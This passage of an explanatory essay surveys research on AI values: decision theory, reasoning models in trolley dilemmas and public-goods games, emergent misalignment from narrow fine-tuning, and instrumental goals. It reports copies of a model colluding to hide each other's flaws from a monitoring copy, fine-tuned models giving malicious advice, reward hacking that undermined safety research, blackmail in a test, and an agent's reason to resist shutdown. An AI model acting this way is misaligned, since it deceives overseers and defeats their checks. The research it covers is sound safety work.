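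An agent's goals can nevertheless give it a reason to change its decision theory. Suppose a machine follows causal decision theory and learns that a predictor will examine it tomorrow. Turning itself into a one-boxer today would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so causal decision theory recommends the change. Writers call the resulting decision theory "son-of-CDT". A machine that follows it would cooperate with copies made after the change, but would still take both boxes if a predictor had examined it before the change. A skilled planner might therefore come to one-box in many situations, whatever its goals, without accepting the evidential argument.

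Values and decision theories can also stand in for each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs one player a point and gives the other two, so it always raises their combined total. Whether two copies cooperate depends on what they want as well as on how they decide:

| | Wants points only for itself | Wants the highest combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | defects | cooperates |
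| Evidential decision theory | cooperates | cooperates |

Two copies of a paperclip maximiser would cooperate under either theory, because a paperclip counts the same whichever copy makes it. Someone who saw two copies cooperate could not tell whether they cared about the total or were selfish agents who expected each other to choose alike. (Public-goods games, in which the other players need not be copies, raise the question of cooperation more broadly.)

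This matters because companies run many copies of the same model at once and sometimes use one copy to check another's work. Anthropic warns that models inclined towards evidential decision theory might cooperate without communicating, which could make it harder to use them to monitor each other. Suppose one copy hides a flaw in a program and a second copy reviews it. If each copy wants its own flaws to go unreported, a reviewer that follows evidential decision theory might reason that copies like it will overlook its flaws if it overlooks this one. A reviewer that follows causal decision theory would see no such benefit in staying silent, and would report the flaw if it gained anything by doing so. But if both copies wanted the flaw to survive because it served a shared goal, the causal reviewer would stay silent too.

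## Reasoning models in moral dilemmas and public-goods games

When the models in Anthropic's test spent longer thinking about decision theory, they moved towards evidential answers. More explicit reasoning could shift moral answers too. Researchers have reported that reasoning models seemed readier to sacrifice one person to save five in life-and-death dilemmas, which is the utilitarian judgement, and more selfish in games where each player can share points or keep them.

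It would be odd if both findings reflected a change in values. A utilitarian counts everyone's gains equally, so it would share whenever sharing raises the group's total. If reasoning made models utilitarian, they should become more generous in the games.

### Levers and footbridges

According to the psychologist Joshua Greene, people give more utilitarian verdicts when they deliberate. In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported a similar pattern in language models. They compared GPT-4o, which answers straight away, with o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They reminded each model that it knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and told it to answer only with yes or no and the number of people who would die. They used a similar prompt about pushing someone off the footbridge to stop the trolley.

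Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test in March 2026 and compared his results with those of the original study. In the original, GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never approved of pushing the person off the footbridge, while o1-mini approved 40.1% of the time.

OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich tested two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and asked each question 1,000 times. o3-mini approved of pulling the lever every time and o3 did so 87.2% of the time, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini, a small non-reasoning model that the original study had left out, approved 99.2% of the time. GPT-4o answered no only 20.7% of the time. In the other 49% of its replies, it refused to answer or discussed the dilemma without choosing, so its low approval rate doesn't mean that it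 objected to pulling the lever.

Himmelreich suspected that "Should I?" sounded like a request for advice and triggered the model's safety training, so he tried other wordings, 100 times each. One described the scene in full instead of naming the problem, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of replies that endorsed killing one person to save five.

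| | Lever: original | Lever: described | Lever: permissible? | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

With the new wordings, all four models nearly always endorsed pulling the lever. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning makes a model's answers in this dilemma firmer but not more utilitarian.

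The footbridge results are different, and he accepts that they partly confirm the original claim. When the prompt described the scene, the reasoning models endorsed pushing 71% and 43% of the time, while the other two models never did. But the reasoning models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt. o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time with the original wording and never with the full description. o3 answered no 88% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible, but only 27% of the time when the prompt described the scene and asked for advice.

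GPT-4o-mini is a weaker counterexample than its 99.2% suggests, because it still answered "yes" 91% of the time in another version of the lever question, where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. GPT-4o's switch from 14% to 100% is better evidence that a model without reasoning can give the utilitarian answer reliably.

GPT-4o's approval of pulling the lever also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, though the wording and model version stayed the same. Himmelreich thinks OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or other software that runs the model. If so, some of what looks like a model's moral verdict comes from outside the neural network. All four models come from one company and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

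### The reasons models give

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show why the model gave it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. They read about 100 answers and sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people with the most years left. The other eight are deontological reasons, which appeal to duties, rights or fairness. They include treating all lives as equal, protecting the vulnerable and obeying the law. Another language model then labelled the reasons in all the answers.

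The researchers compared each of six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary model. When the groups differed in size, the reasoning model chose to save the larger one more often in all six pairs, and in five pairs it also gave a higher proportion of consequentialist reasons. The biggest change was in Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.58 for saving the larger group, while a version trained to reason scored 0.87. DeepSeek's V3 already scored 0.94, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, scored 0.96.

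Samway and colleagues also varied whether the models gave their reasons before or after deciding. The models scored 0.79 for saving the larger group when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. But a smaller share of their reasons was consequentialist when they reasoned first, about 53% against 62%.

The way the reasons were labelled explains some of this. Treating all lives as equal counts as deontological, yet models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group. If every life counts equally, five outweigh one, as utilitarians would agree. Samway and colleagues also suspect that models that decide before giving reasons rely more on associations with particular kinds of people. For example, such a model might save one doctor instead of five criminals. Reasoning may therefore have made the models less prejudiced without making them more utilitarian.

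These dilemmas are also a poor test of utilitarianism because someone dies whichever way the car goes, and many people who reject the theory would still save the larger group. The footbridge dilemma is a better test because five people survive only if someone uses another person's body to stop the trolley.

### When copies discuss a dilemma

Models can affect each other's moral judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. Each model first answered alone, and then copies of it discussed the dilemma in pairs or threes for six rounds.

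The groups gave higher ratings than lone models did to direct, personal harm, such as pushing someone to their death. The researchers estimate that if a lone model has a 50% chance of rating such an act above a given point on the scale, a model in a group has about a 64% chance. All six models shifted in this way, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings of impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

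The shift could be partly an effect of longer reasoning, since a discussion gives a model more text to work from. But QwQ and Qwen3 also shifted, and they were already reasoning models.

In earlier research, human groups also gave more utilitarian answers than individuals, because they gave more weight to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that some models instead became more impartial between strangers and people they were close to, while others became less sensitive to moral rules. Two models can therefore give the same utilitarian rating even if only one has moved closer to the equal concern for everyone that utilitarianism requires.

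### A game for four players

A public-goods game tests whether players will give up something of their own for the benefit of a group. In the version used by Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them all into a common pot, without knowing what the others will do. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing. One player's final score depends on the others as follows:

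| Others who give | Score if this player gives | Score if this player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

If all four players give their points, each ends with 200. If one keeps its points while the others give, the pot of 300 doubles to 600 and each player gets 150. The player who kept its points ends with 250 and the others with 150. Keeping earns a player 50 points more than giving, whatever the others do. But if everyone keeps their points, they all end with 100, half of what they would have if everyone gave.

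A player that gives loses 50 points, and the other three players gain 50 each. A player that cares only about its own score will normally keep its points, and a utilitarian will give. A player that values another player's point at *w* times one of its own will give if 150*w* is more than 50, that is, if *w* is above one third.

Even a selfish player may give if it follows evidential decision theory and expects the others to choose as it does. In this game, giving has the higher expected score if each of the others is more than two-thirds likely to make the same choice.

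### What reasoning did to cooperation

Li and Shirado took their title from an experiment by David Rand and colleagues in which people who decided faster were more likely to contribute, a result researchers still dispute. To see whether language models behave similarly, they compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same companies. They also used a dictator game, in which a model with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none. Each model played each game 100 times.

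| | Gave in the public-goods game | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50 points |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 42 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 47 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 30 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 28 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 41 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% | 32 points |

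The reasoning version was less generous in every pair. Google's model almost stopped contributing, while Claude hardly changed.

o1 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in how much they reason. Li and Shirado therefore also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps. Its contributions fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through 15 steps, and they also fell sharply when the researchers asked it to reflect on its first answer and respond again. Since the model was the same throughout, extra training can't explain the drop. But in one example the steps ended with making sure that the choice served self-interest, although the instructions had set no such goal.

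The researchers then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. In all-o1 groups, players contributed about a fifth of the time, and the groups earned 740 points on average, against 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. (The figures seem to be a group's combined gain, which would be 4,000 if everyone always gave.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while the others gave. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and in groups with two of each, cooperation settled below 50%.

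### Paying to punish

People will often pay to punish someone who breaks a norm of sharing. In one of Li and Shirado's games, player B gains 30 points by taking from player C, who loses 50. The model, a bystander, can pay 6 points to take 30 from B. GPT-4o paid in 98 of 100 games, and the reasoning model o1 paid in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less often than its non-reasoning counterpart, but DeepSeek R1 punished every time, slightly more often than V3.

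In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, each agent chose to join either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that didn't, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and shared it among the group's members. Members of the group that allowed punishment received another 20 tokens, and each one they spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

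| | Average contribution | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

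The ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models, as the paper's title suggests. However, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. This is the only comparison in the table that varies the amount of reasoning within one model, but it is weak evidence because the researchers ran the high-reasoning setting only once.

Each punishment destroyed four tokens, the one spent and the three taken away, whereas rewards only moved tokens from one player to another. With medium effort, o3-mini's agents always joined the group that allowed punishment. Their contributions alone would have earned them about 46.6 tokens a round, but they ended with 41.5 because of punishment. People in the human experiment that inspired the study contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

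In explaining its choices, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff when there was no punishment. Llama wrote that large contributions would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Unless rewards from other players made up the difference, Llama was wrong about its own payoff, and at least some of its cooperation may have come from that mistake.

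### Newer models

Results on newer models don't show a general fall in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including some from early 2026, on four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public-goods game, most played for ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its reasoning ability was.

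Affonso tested some models with and without reasoning, and they cooperated about equally often either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time.

The range from 1.5% to 71.5% probably exaggerates how different the models are. The smaller models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, but the largest played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing. The opponent's behavior greatly affects how often a model cooperates, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected.

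de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave older and newer models the same scripted partners in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation stayed at about 57% from Claude 3.5 to the reasoning model Claude 4.6, and rose from 42.9% in GPT-4o to 54.4% in GPT-5.2. The newer models, taken together, cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and only 17.7% of the time with exploitative ones. The older and newer models also differ in size and training, so these changes may not be due to reasoning.

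Neither experiment directly contradicts Li and Shirado's result. Their main game had a single round, so a selfish player had nothing to gain by giving. In a repeated game, a selfish player can gain by cooperating, because a partner may cooperate in return. A model can therefore cooperate for 20 rounds and still keep its points in a game played once.

de Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever its partner does. A selfish player and a generous one should both cooperate every time. The newer models did, but the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time. This is a warning against treating the older models' generosity in other games as a considered choice, since they often failed to see what was good for themselves.

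### Why reasoning might make models less generous

Self-interest could explain GPT-4o's fall to 33%, but not what the same reasoning models did in other games. A model that thinks for longer may notice that it earns more by keeping its points. But a purely selfish player would give nothing in the dictator game, where o1 gave away 42 points on average, and wouldn't give up 6 points to punish a stranger, as DeepSeek R1 did every time. Concern for fairness explains these choices better. In the dictator game the partner starts with nothing, so a gift makes the result more equal, while contributing to a common pot may leave the giver with less than everyone else.

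Another possibility is that training rewards winning. Li and Shirado point out that some reasoning techniques go back to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and suggest that reasoning models may treat other games the same way as a result. The history of a technique is weak evidence about what a model learned from it. The Kimi experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model defect, but that model was trained on the game itself. Differences in training would explain why cooperation depends so much on the developer, but not why GPT-4o became less generous without any further training.

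A model may also treat the game as a maths exercise. Much like a textbook question, the prompt gives rules and numbers and requires a choice without setting a goal. In an example from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model identifies the public-goods game as a "classic game theory scenario" and notes that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. A model that treats contributing nothing as the expected answer may give that answer even if it places no value on the points.

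This could also explain why o1-mini seemed utilitarian in the dilemmas and selfish in the public-goods game. The model may have done the most obvious calculation in each case. In the dilemmas, five lives are more than one, and in the game, a token kept is worth more to a player than the fraction of it that comes back from a large group's pot. A fixed level of concern for others would not easily explain both results.

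The maths explanation also has problems. In the dictator game, too, the textbook answer is that a selfish player gives nothing, but the reasoning models gave something. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced their instructions with a story for Llama and o1-mini, and both models behaved much as before. If o1-mini had kept its tokens only because the prompt looked like an exercise, the story should have changed its behaviour more.

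Each explanation probably accounts for part of the effect. The prompts in both public-goods studies don't specify a goal, so a model has to supply one, and its training influences whether that is its own score, the group's total or a fair division. Reasoning then helps it choose the move that serves that goal. This would explain why reasoning changed Google's older model so much and Claude so little, though nobody has tested it by giving the same model different goals and varying how long it reasons.

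### What a verdict or a move reveals

A model's approval of pushing someone off the footbridge to save five others doesn't show that it plans its own actions by their consequences, and may not reflect utilitarian values. Himmelreich cites research on people by Guy Kahane and colleagues, who found that approval of such sacrifices can be associated with self-centred or antisocial attitudes. Someone may approve because he cares equally about all six people, or because he doesn't much mind killing.

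A single move in a game is just as ambiguous. A player may contribute because it cares about the others, wants to follow a norm, fears punishment, expects similar players to make the same choice or has misunderstood the scoring. The last round of a repeated game rules out some of these explanations, because nobody can return a favour or take revenge afterwards. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected, although their overall cooperation rates were almost the same. GPT-5.2's earlier cooperation therefore looks instrumental. Claude's may reflect something it values for its own sake, but Affonso, who found a similar pattern, warns that such models may just not apply the reasoning that leads to defecting at the end.

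Experimenters could learn more by varying how much the pot is multiplied. If they tripled it in the four-player game, a player who gave would lose 25 points and the others would gain 225 in total. If they multiplied it by only 1.2, the giver would lose 70 and the others would gain 90. A model that gives when the pot is doubled or tripled, but not when it is multiplied by 1.2, acts as if another player's point were worth between about a third and four fifths of its own. Similar estimates from other games would be much better evidence of a stable standard than any single cooperation rate.

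Even then, the points are imaginary. Unlike a person who gives away £100, a model that gives away 100 points loses nothing it could have used. A more demanding test would let the model share something it needed for its own task, such as a limited allowance of computing time.

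## Narrow training that changes a model's values broadly

A model's moves in a game don't clearly show its values, but researchers can also retrain a model on one small task and check what else about it changes. In early 2025 Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues discovered by accident that chatbots they had trained to write unsafe computer code also began giving malicious advice about everyday life. The training changed the chatbots' values while leaving most of their competence alone, which shouldn't happen if competence fixes a model's values.

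### From unsafe code to malicious advice

The training set contained 6,000 examples, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. In each, a user makes an ordinary request, such as for a function that copies a file, and the reply contains code with a weakness a hacker could exploit. No label or comment marks the code as unsafe. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on these examples, then asked them about subjects other than programming. One reply expressed a wish to kill humans who were dangerous to the model. Another, responding to a prompt about being fed up with a husband, suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze in them.

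The fine-tuned models gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want, and "emergent" here means that nobody trained it to act that way.

Training on the code had not simply removed the models' safety training. A model trained on the code still refused a request for a napalm recipe. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than this model did.

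Fine-tuning alone doesn't cause the change either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with both secure and insecure answers to the same programming requests. They also wrote 6,000 questions in each of several other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became malicious in other fields after training on wrong answers in any one field, but never after training on correct answers. When asked for quick ways to make money after training on bad car advice, it listed robbing a bank first.

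The experiment tests the link between competence and values only if the models stay competent. Wang and colleagues threw out incoherent answers and sampled new ones, so the answers they counted came from models that could still understand a question and reply fluently. Exam scores would be better evidence of competence. In experiments with reinforcement learning, the models became less coherent as well as more malicious during training, so they probably lost some competence.

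OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on 120 examples of secure code brought GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers back to 0%. So few examples could hardly have retaught the model much that it had forgotten, which suggests that most of what it had learned before the narrow training survived.

Quick recoveries can mislead, however. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a smaller model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, and 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to realign it. The model also resisted a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

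### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Training a model on bad medical advice can change its values broadly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this effect. Before it was known, most people would probably have guessed that the model would give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same.

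Soligo and colleagues trained a model to learn only the narrow fault by adding a penalty that grew as its answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. Training without the penalty produced the broad fault, and they compared the two results to find out why.

The broad fault was more efficient, reaching a lower "loss" with a smaller change to the model. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in the training examples. The broad fault was also more stable, because small random disturbances to what the model had learned did less damage. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training the narrowly bad model, it became broadly bad.

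It seems odd that a model should get better at giving bad medical advice by also becoming bad at everything else. One proposed explanation is that a narrowly bad model has to decide whether each question is medical, and mistakes are expensive. For each example, the training adds −ln *p* to the loss, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the answer in that example. Suppose a broadly bad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A narrowly bad model gives the bad answer 0.95 on 98 questions out of 100, but takes the other two for non-medical questions and gives it only 0.01. Its average loss is

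0.98 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.02 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.050 + 0.092 = 0.142

The narrow model does better on 98 questions but still has the higher loss, so training favours the broad one. Nobody has confirmed that this happens, and language models are usually good at recognising medical questions.

If it is right, this explanation accounts for why a model might learn "be bad" rather than "be bad about medicine", but not why it would treat bad medical advice, praise for Nazis and antifreeze muffins as the same kind of thing.

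Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, thinks narrow training can change a model's values broadly because models learn characters from human writing. In a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), he described a chatbot as a model playing the part of a helpful assistant. On his account, fine-tuning on sabotaged code shifts that part toward a generally malicious person, because human writing contains many such people and hardly any who sneak flaws into other people's programs but are otherwise honest and kind.

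Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns, and found one pattern that became more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, it is most active in quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. A reasoning model they rewarded for insecure code sometimes wrote about having a "bad boy persona" in its intermediate steps.

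That experiment used reinforcement learning, whose scores carry far less information than written examples of bad behaviour, yet the misalignment still spread. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had some representation of a bad character, which the training only had to bring out.

Evans's group also produced misalignment without any bad examples. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the fine-tuning data contained no politics. The model's existing knowledge helped determine its new values, since a model never trained on text about Hitler could not have connected these facts to him.

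This may be why greater competence doesn't prevent the effect. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo was misaligned less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini was misaligned only when the question asked for code. Evans says that researchers still don't understand well how the effect varies with a model's ability, but that it seems to occur in bigger models too.

### One bad character or several

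Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the fine-tuned models have not switched to a generally evil character. They recorded the original models' internal activity on the training questions and on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. The closer a prompt's activity was to the average for the training questions, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer was. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and used the network layer with the strongest link, so the correlation for single prompts would be weaker. Models merely instructed to be evil showed, on average, almost no such pattern.

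They also disputed Soligo and colleagues' finding that models trained on different harmful data share one internal direction, meaning a particular pattern of change in the network's activity. In a model called Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The version trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

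These results count against the idea that a single internal mechanism makes a model evil. They are less of a problem for Evans's explanation, because human writing contains more than one kind of bad character, and a reckless doctor need not resemble a saboteur. A model may also lose good characters when it takes on bad ones. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some internal patterns become weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour.

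A change of character can also be confined to certain subjects. Evans's group trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous if they contained fish or seafood and were otherwise normal. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The misalignment spread beyond recipes, but only to subjects related to the sea, so a developer who tested the model on ordinary questions would have thought it safe.

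### Moral judgement that leaks into grammar and prices

English speakers use the word "good" for kind acts, correct sentences and valuable watches. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, suspect that models trained on such text mix up these kinds of value. They wrote 17 sentences about acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The correlation between ratings of the acts' morality and the sentences' grammar was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The model gave a grammatically correct sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

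Price judgments were distorted more. Cho and colleagues added a background object to each sentence, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked for ratings of economic value. Qwen's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at no more than 0.30 with the object's price. The scale may have made this worse because it ran from about $0 to over $1 million, while the watches in one example cost between $25 and $7,500. That left little room for real price differences to affect the ratings.

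The leak mostly ran one way. Qwen's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, and bad grammar hardly affected them.

To test whether moral information was causing the errors, Cho and colleagues found a moral direction in the models' internal activity by comparing 48 good acts with 48 bad ones. They then reversed the activity along that direction while the models rated grammar and prices, because removing it had given unreliable results in their checks. Both kinds of rating improved. The correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and real prices partially recovered, rising from 0.20 to at most 0.55.

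Models that had only been pretrained already showed the entanglement, so training as an assistant can't be its only cause. Large closed models mostly didn't show it in their answers, but the small GPT-5.4 nano did when it rated prices. Among the models whose size is public, bigger ones were no less prone to it.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the effects of narrow training spread so widely because models already represent different kinds of badness close together, so that insecure code is near cruelty because both are bad. They have not yet tested the connection. Li and colleagues found near-zero similarity between insecure code and bad medical advice, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

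The price of a watch is a fact, so these errors show value judgements distorting beliefs about the world. Evans describes a similar case in which Claude rated the AI investment bubble less likely to burst when users mentioned that they might invest in its maker, Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Both cases give some support to Taylor's doubt that designers can easily separate an agent's beliefs from its values.

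### Learning to cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a chatbot on sabotaged code, but a model can learn to cheat during ordinary reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to get high scores on coding exercises without solving them. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the model became dishonest well beyond coding and tried to undermine safety research.

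Learning to cheat does not always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues found that a model which had learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, describes a large model that did many harmful things to earn reward but stayed aligned in tests with no obvious grader.

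That last model misbehaved only where doing so could raise its score, so it resembles a single-minded planner more than a model with a generally bad character. Learning to cheat may therefore give one model a bad character and another the goal of earning rewards. The two would need different tests, because a reward-seeking model could still give good answers to questions about its wishes or someone's marriage.

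### The same knowledge with different values

In these experiments, the kind model and the malicious one share the same pretraining and differ by a few thousand training examples. Both could draw on whatever GPT-4o knew about poisons and the law. This supports the possibility claim, at least for systems of this ability, because it shows that models with opposed values can use the same knowledge.

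The experiments also bear on whether knowing what is right motivates a model to do it. When Betley's group asked a model trained on insecure code to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15, and it rated its own alignment at 40. If those ratings reflect knowledge, the model could tell that its behaviour was bad and continued anyway. But a model playing a villain might also give itself low ratings as part of the role.

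Most answers were still harmless, and Evans says of the models, "They're not coherent," so the new values were not a settled goal. Cruelty and contempt for humans are also common in human writing, so the results don't show that a developer could as easily give a language model an overriding desire for paperclips.

A designer also can't easily adjust one value at a time, since changing one value in these models often changes others. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on a few preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their simulated panel of citizens, should therefore check preferences that the training didn't cover.

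This is evidence for the tendency claim, since ordinary training favours some combinations of values over others. It is weaker evidence against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which is about how well a finished agent can pursue an odd goal. Soligo and colleagues measured how easily training produces and preserves an odd combination of values. By using a penalty, they also showed that designers can produce a helpful assistant with one narrow fault if they make the effort.

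### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If training on bad code can make a model cruel, training on a little good behaviour might make it good in general. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's recovery after 120 examples of secure code as a sign that "alignment also generalizes strongly". But GPT-4o was a well-behaved assistant before the experiment, so the secure code may only have restored a character that extensive earlier training had built.

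Evans expects that narrow ethical training would improve a misaligned model's behaviour in other areas. Anthropic's response to Claude's readiness to blackmail someone in a test offers slight evidence for this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the company taught the model reasons for being good as well as rules. Reasons should help more than rules if a model can apply them to situations that the rules don't cover.

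But Evans thinks good character is harder to produce than bad character, because developers need it to be so reliable. If a billion people each have one conversation a month with a chatbot, and one conversation in a thousand goes badly wrong, a million go wrong every month. Developers also want a particular kind of goodness that carefully balances ethics with doing what users ask. No familiar human character quite fits it, and almost any departure from it counts as misalignment.

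Yudkowsky and Soares are more doubtful. They call the result a minor piece of good news in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it may make relatively weak AI systems more useful than they had expected but matters little for superintelligence.

One of their reasons is that a "goodness" direction inside a model is probably not goodness itself. It might give too much weight to what most people approve of and too little to uncomfortable truths. The difference would seldom matter in ordinary conversations, but a superintelligence that pushed the world as far as it could in that direction would reach situations where the difference mattered a great deal.

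The value entanglement results don't settle this. Qwen's moral ratings agreed very closely with people's, so even a small model can learn what people think of kidney donors and fraudsters. But it's easy to guess what most people think of each of the 17 acts, so a model that simply tracked social approval would have scored just as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. They compare a model's characters to masks, and say the important part is the machinery that chooses which mask to wear. Evans currently guesses that no hidden agent of this kind is behind most of what today's models do, and that their more sophisticated behaviour comes from the characters themselves. If he is right, giving a model a good character would solve much of the problem. Developers would still need to know that the character was the same in every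 setting, because the model trained on data about poisoned seafood seemed decent in conversations that didn't mention the sea.

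## Agents trained to plan by consequences

Even without malice, a paperclip maximiser would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could make no paperclips afterwards. A machine whose only goal was to cure malaria would have the same kind of reason. If nearly every goal gives a skilled planner the same intermediate aims, planning skill may give an agent something like values, whatever its ultimate goal.

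### Aims that serve almost any goal

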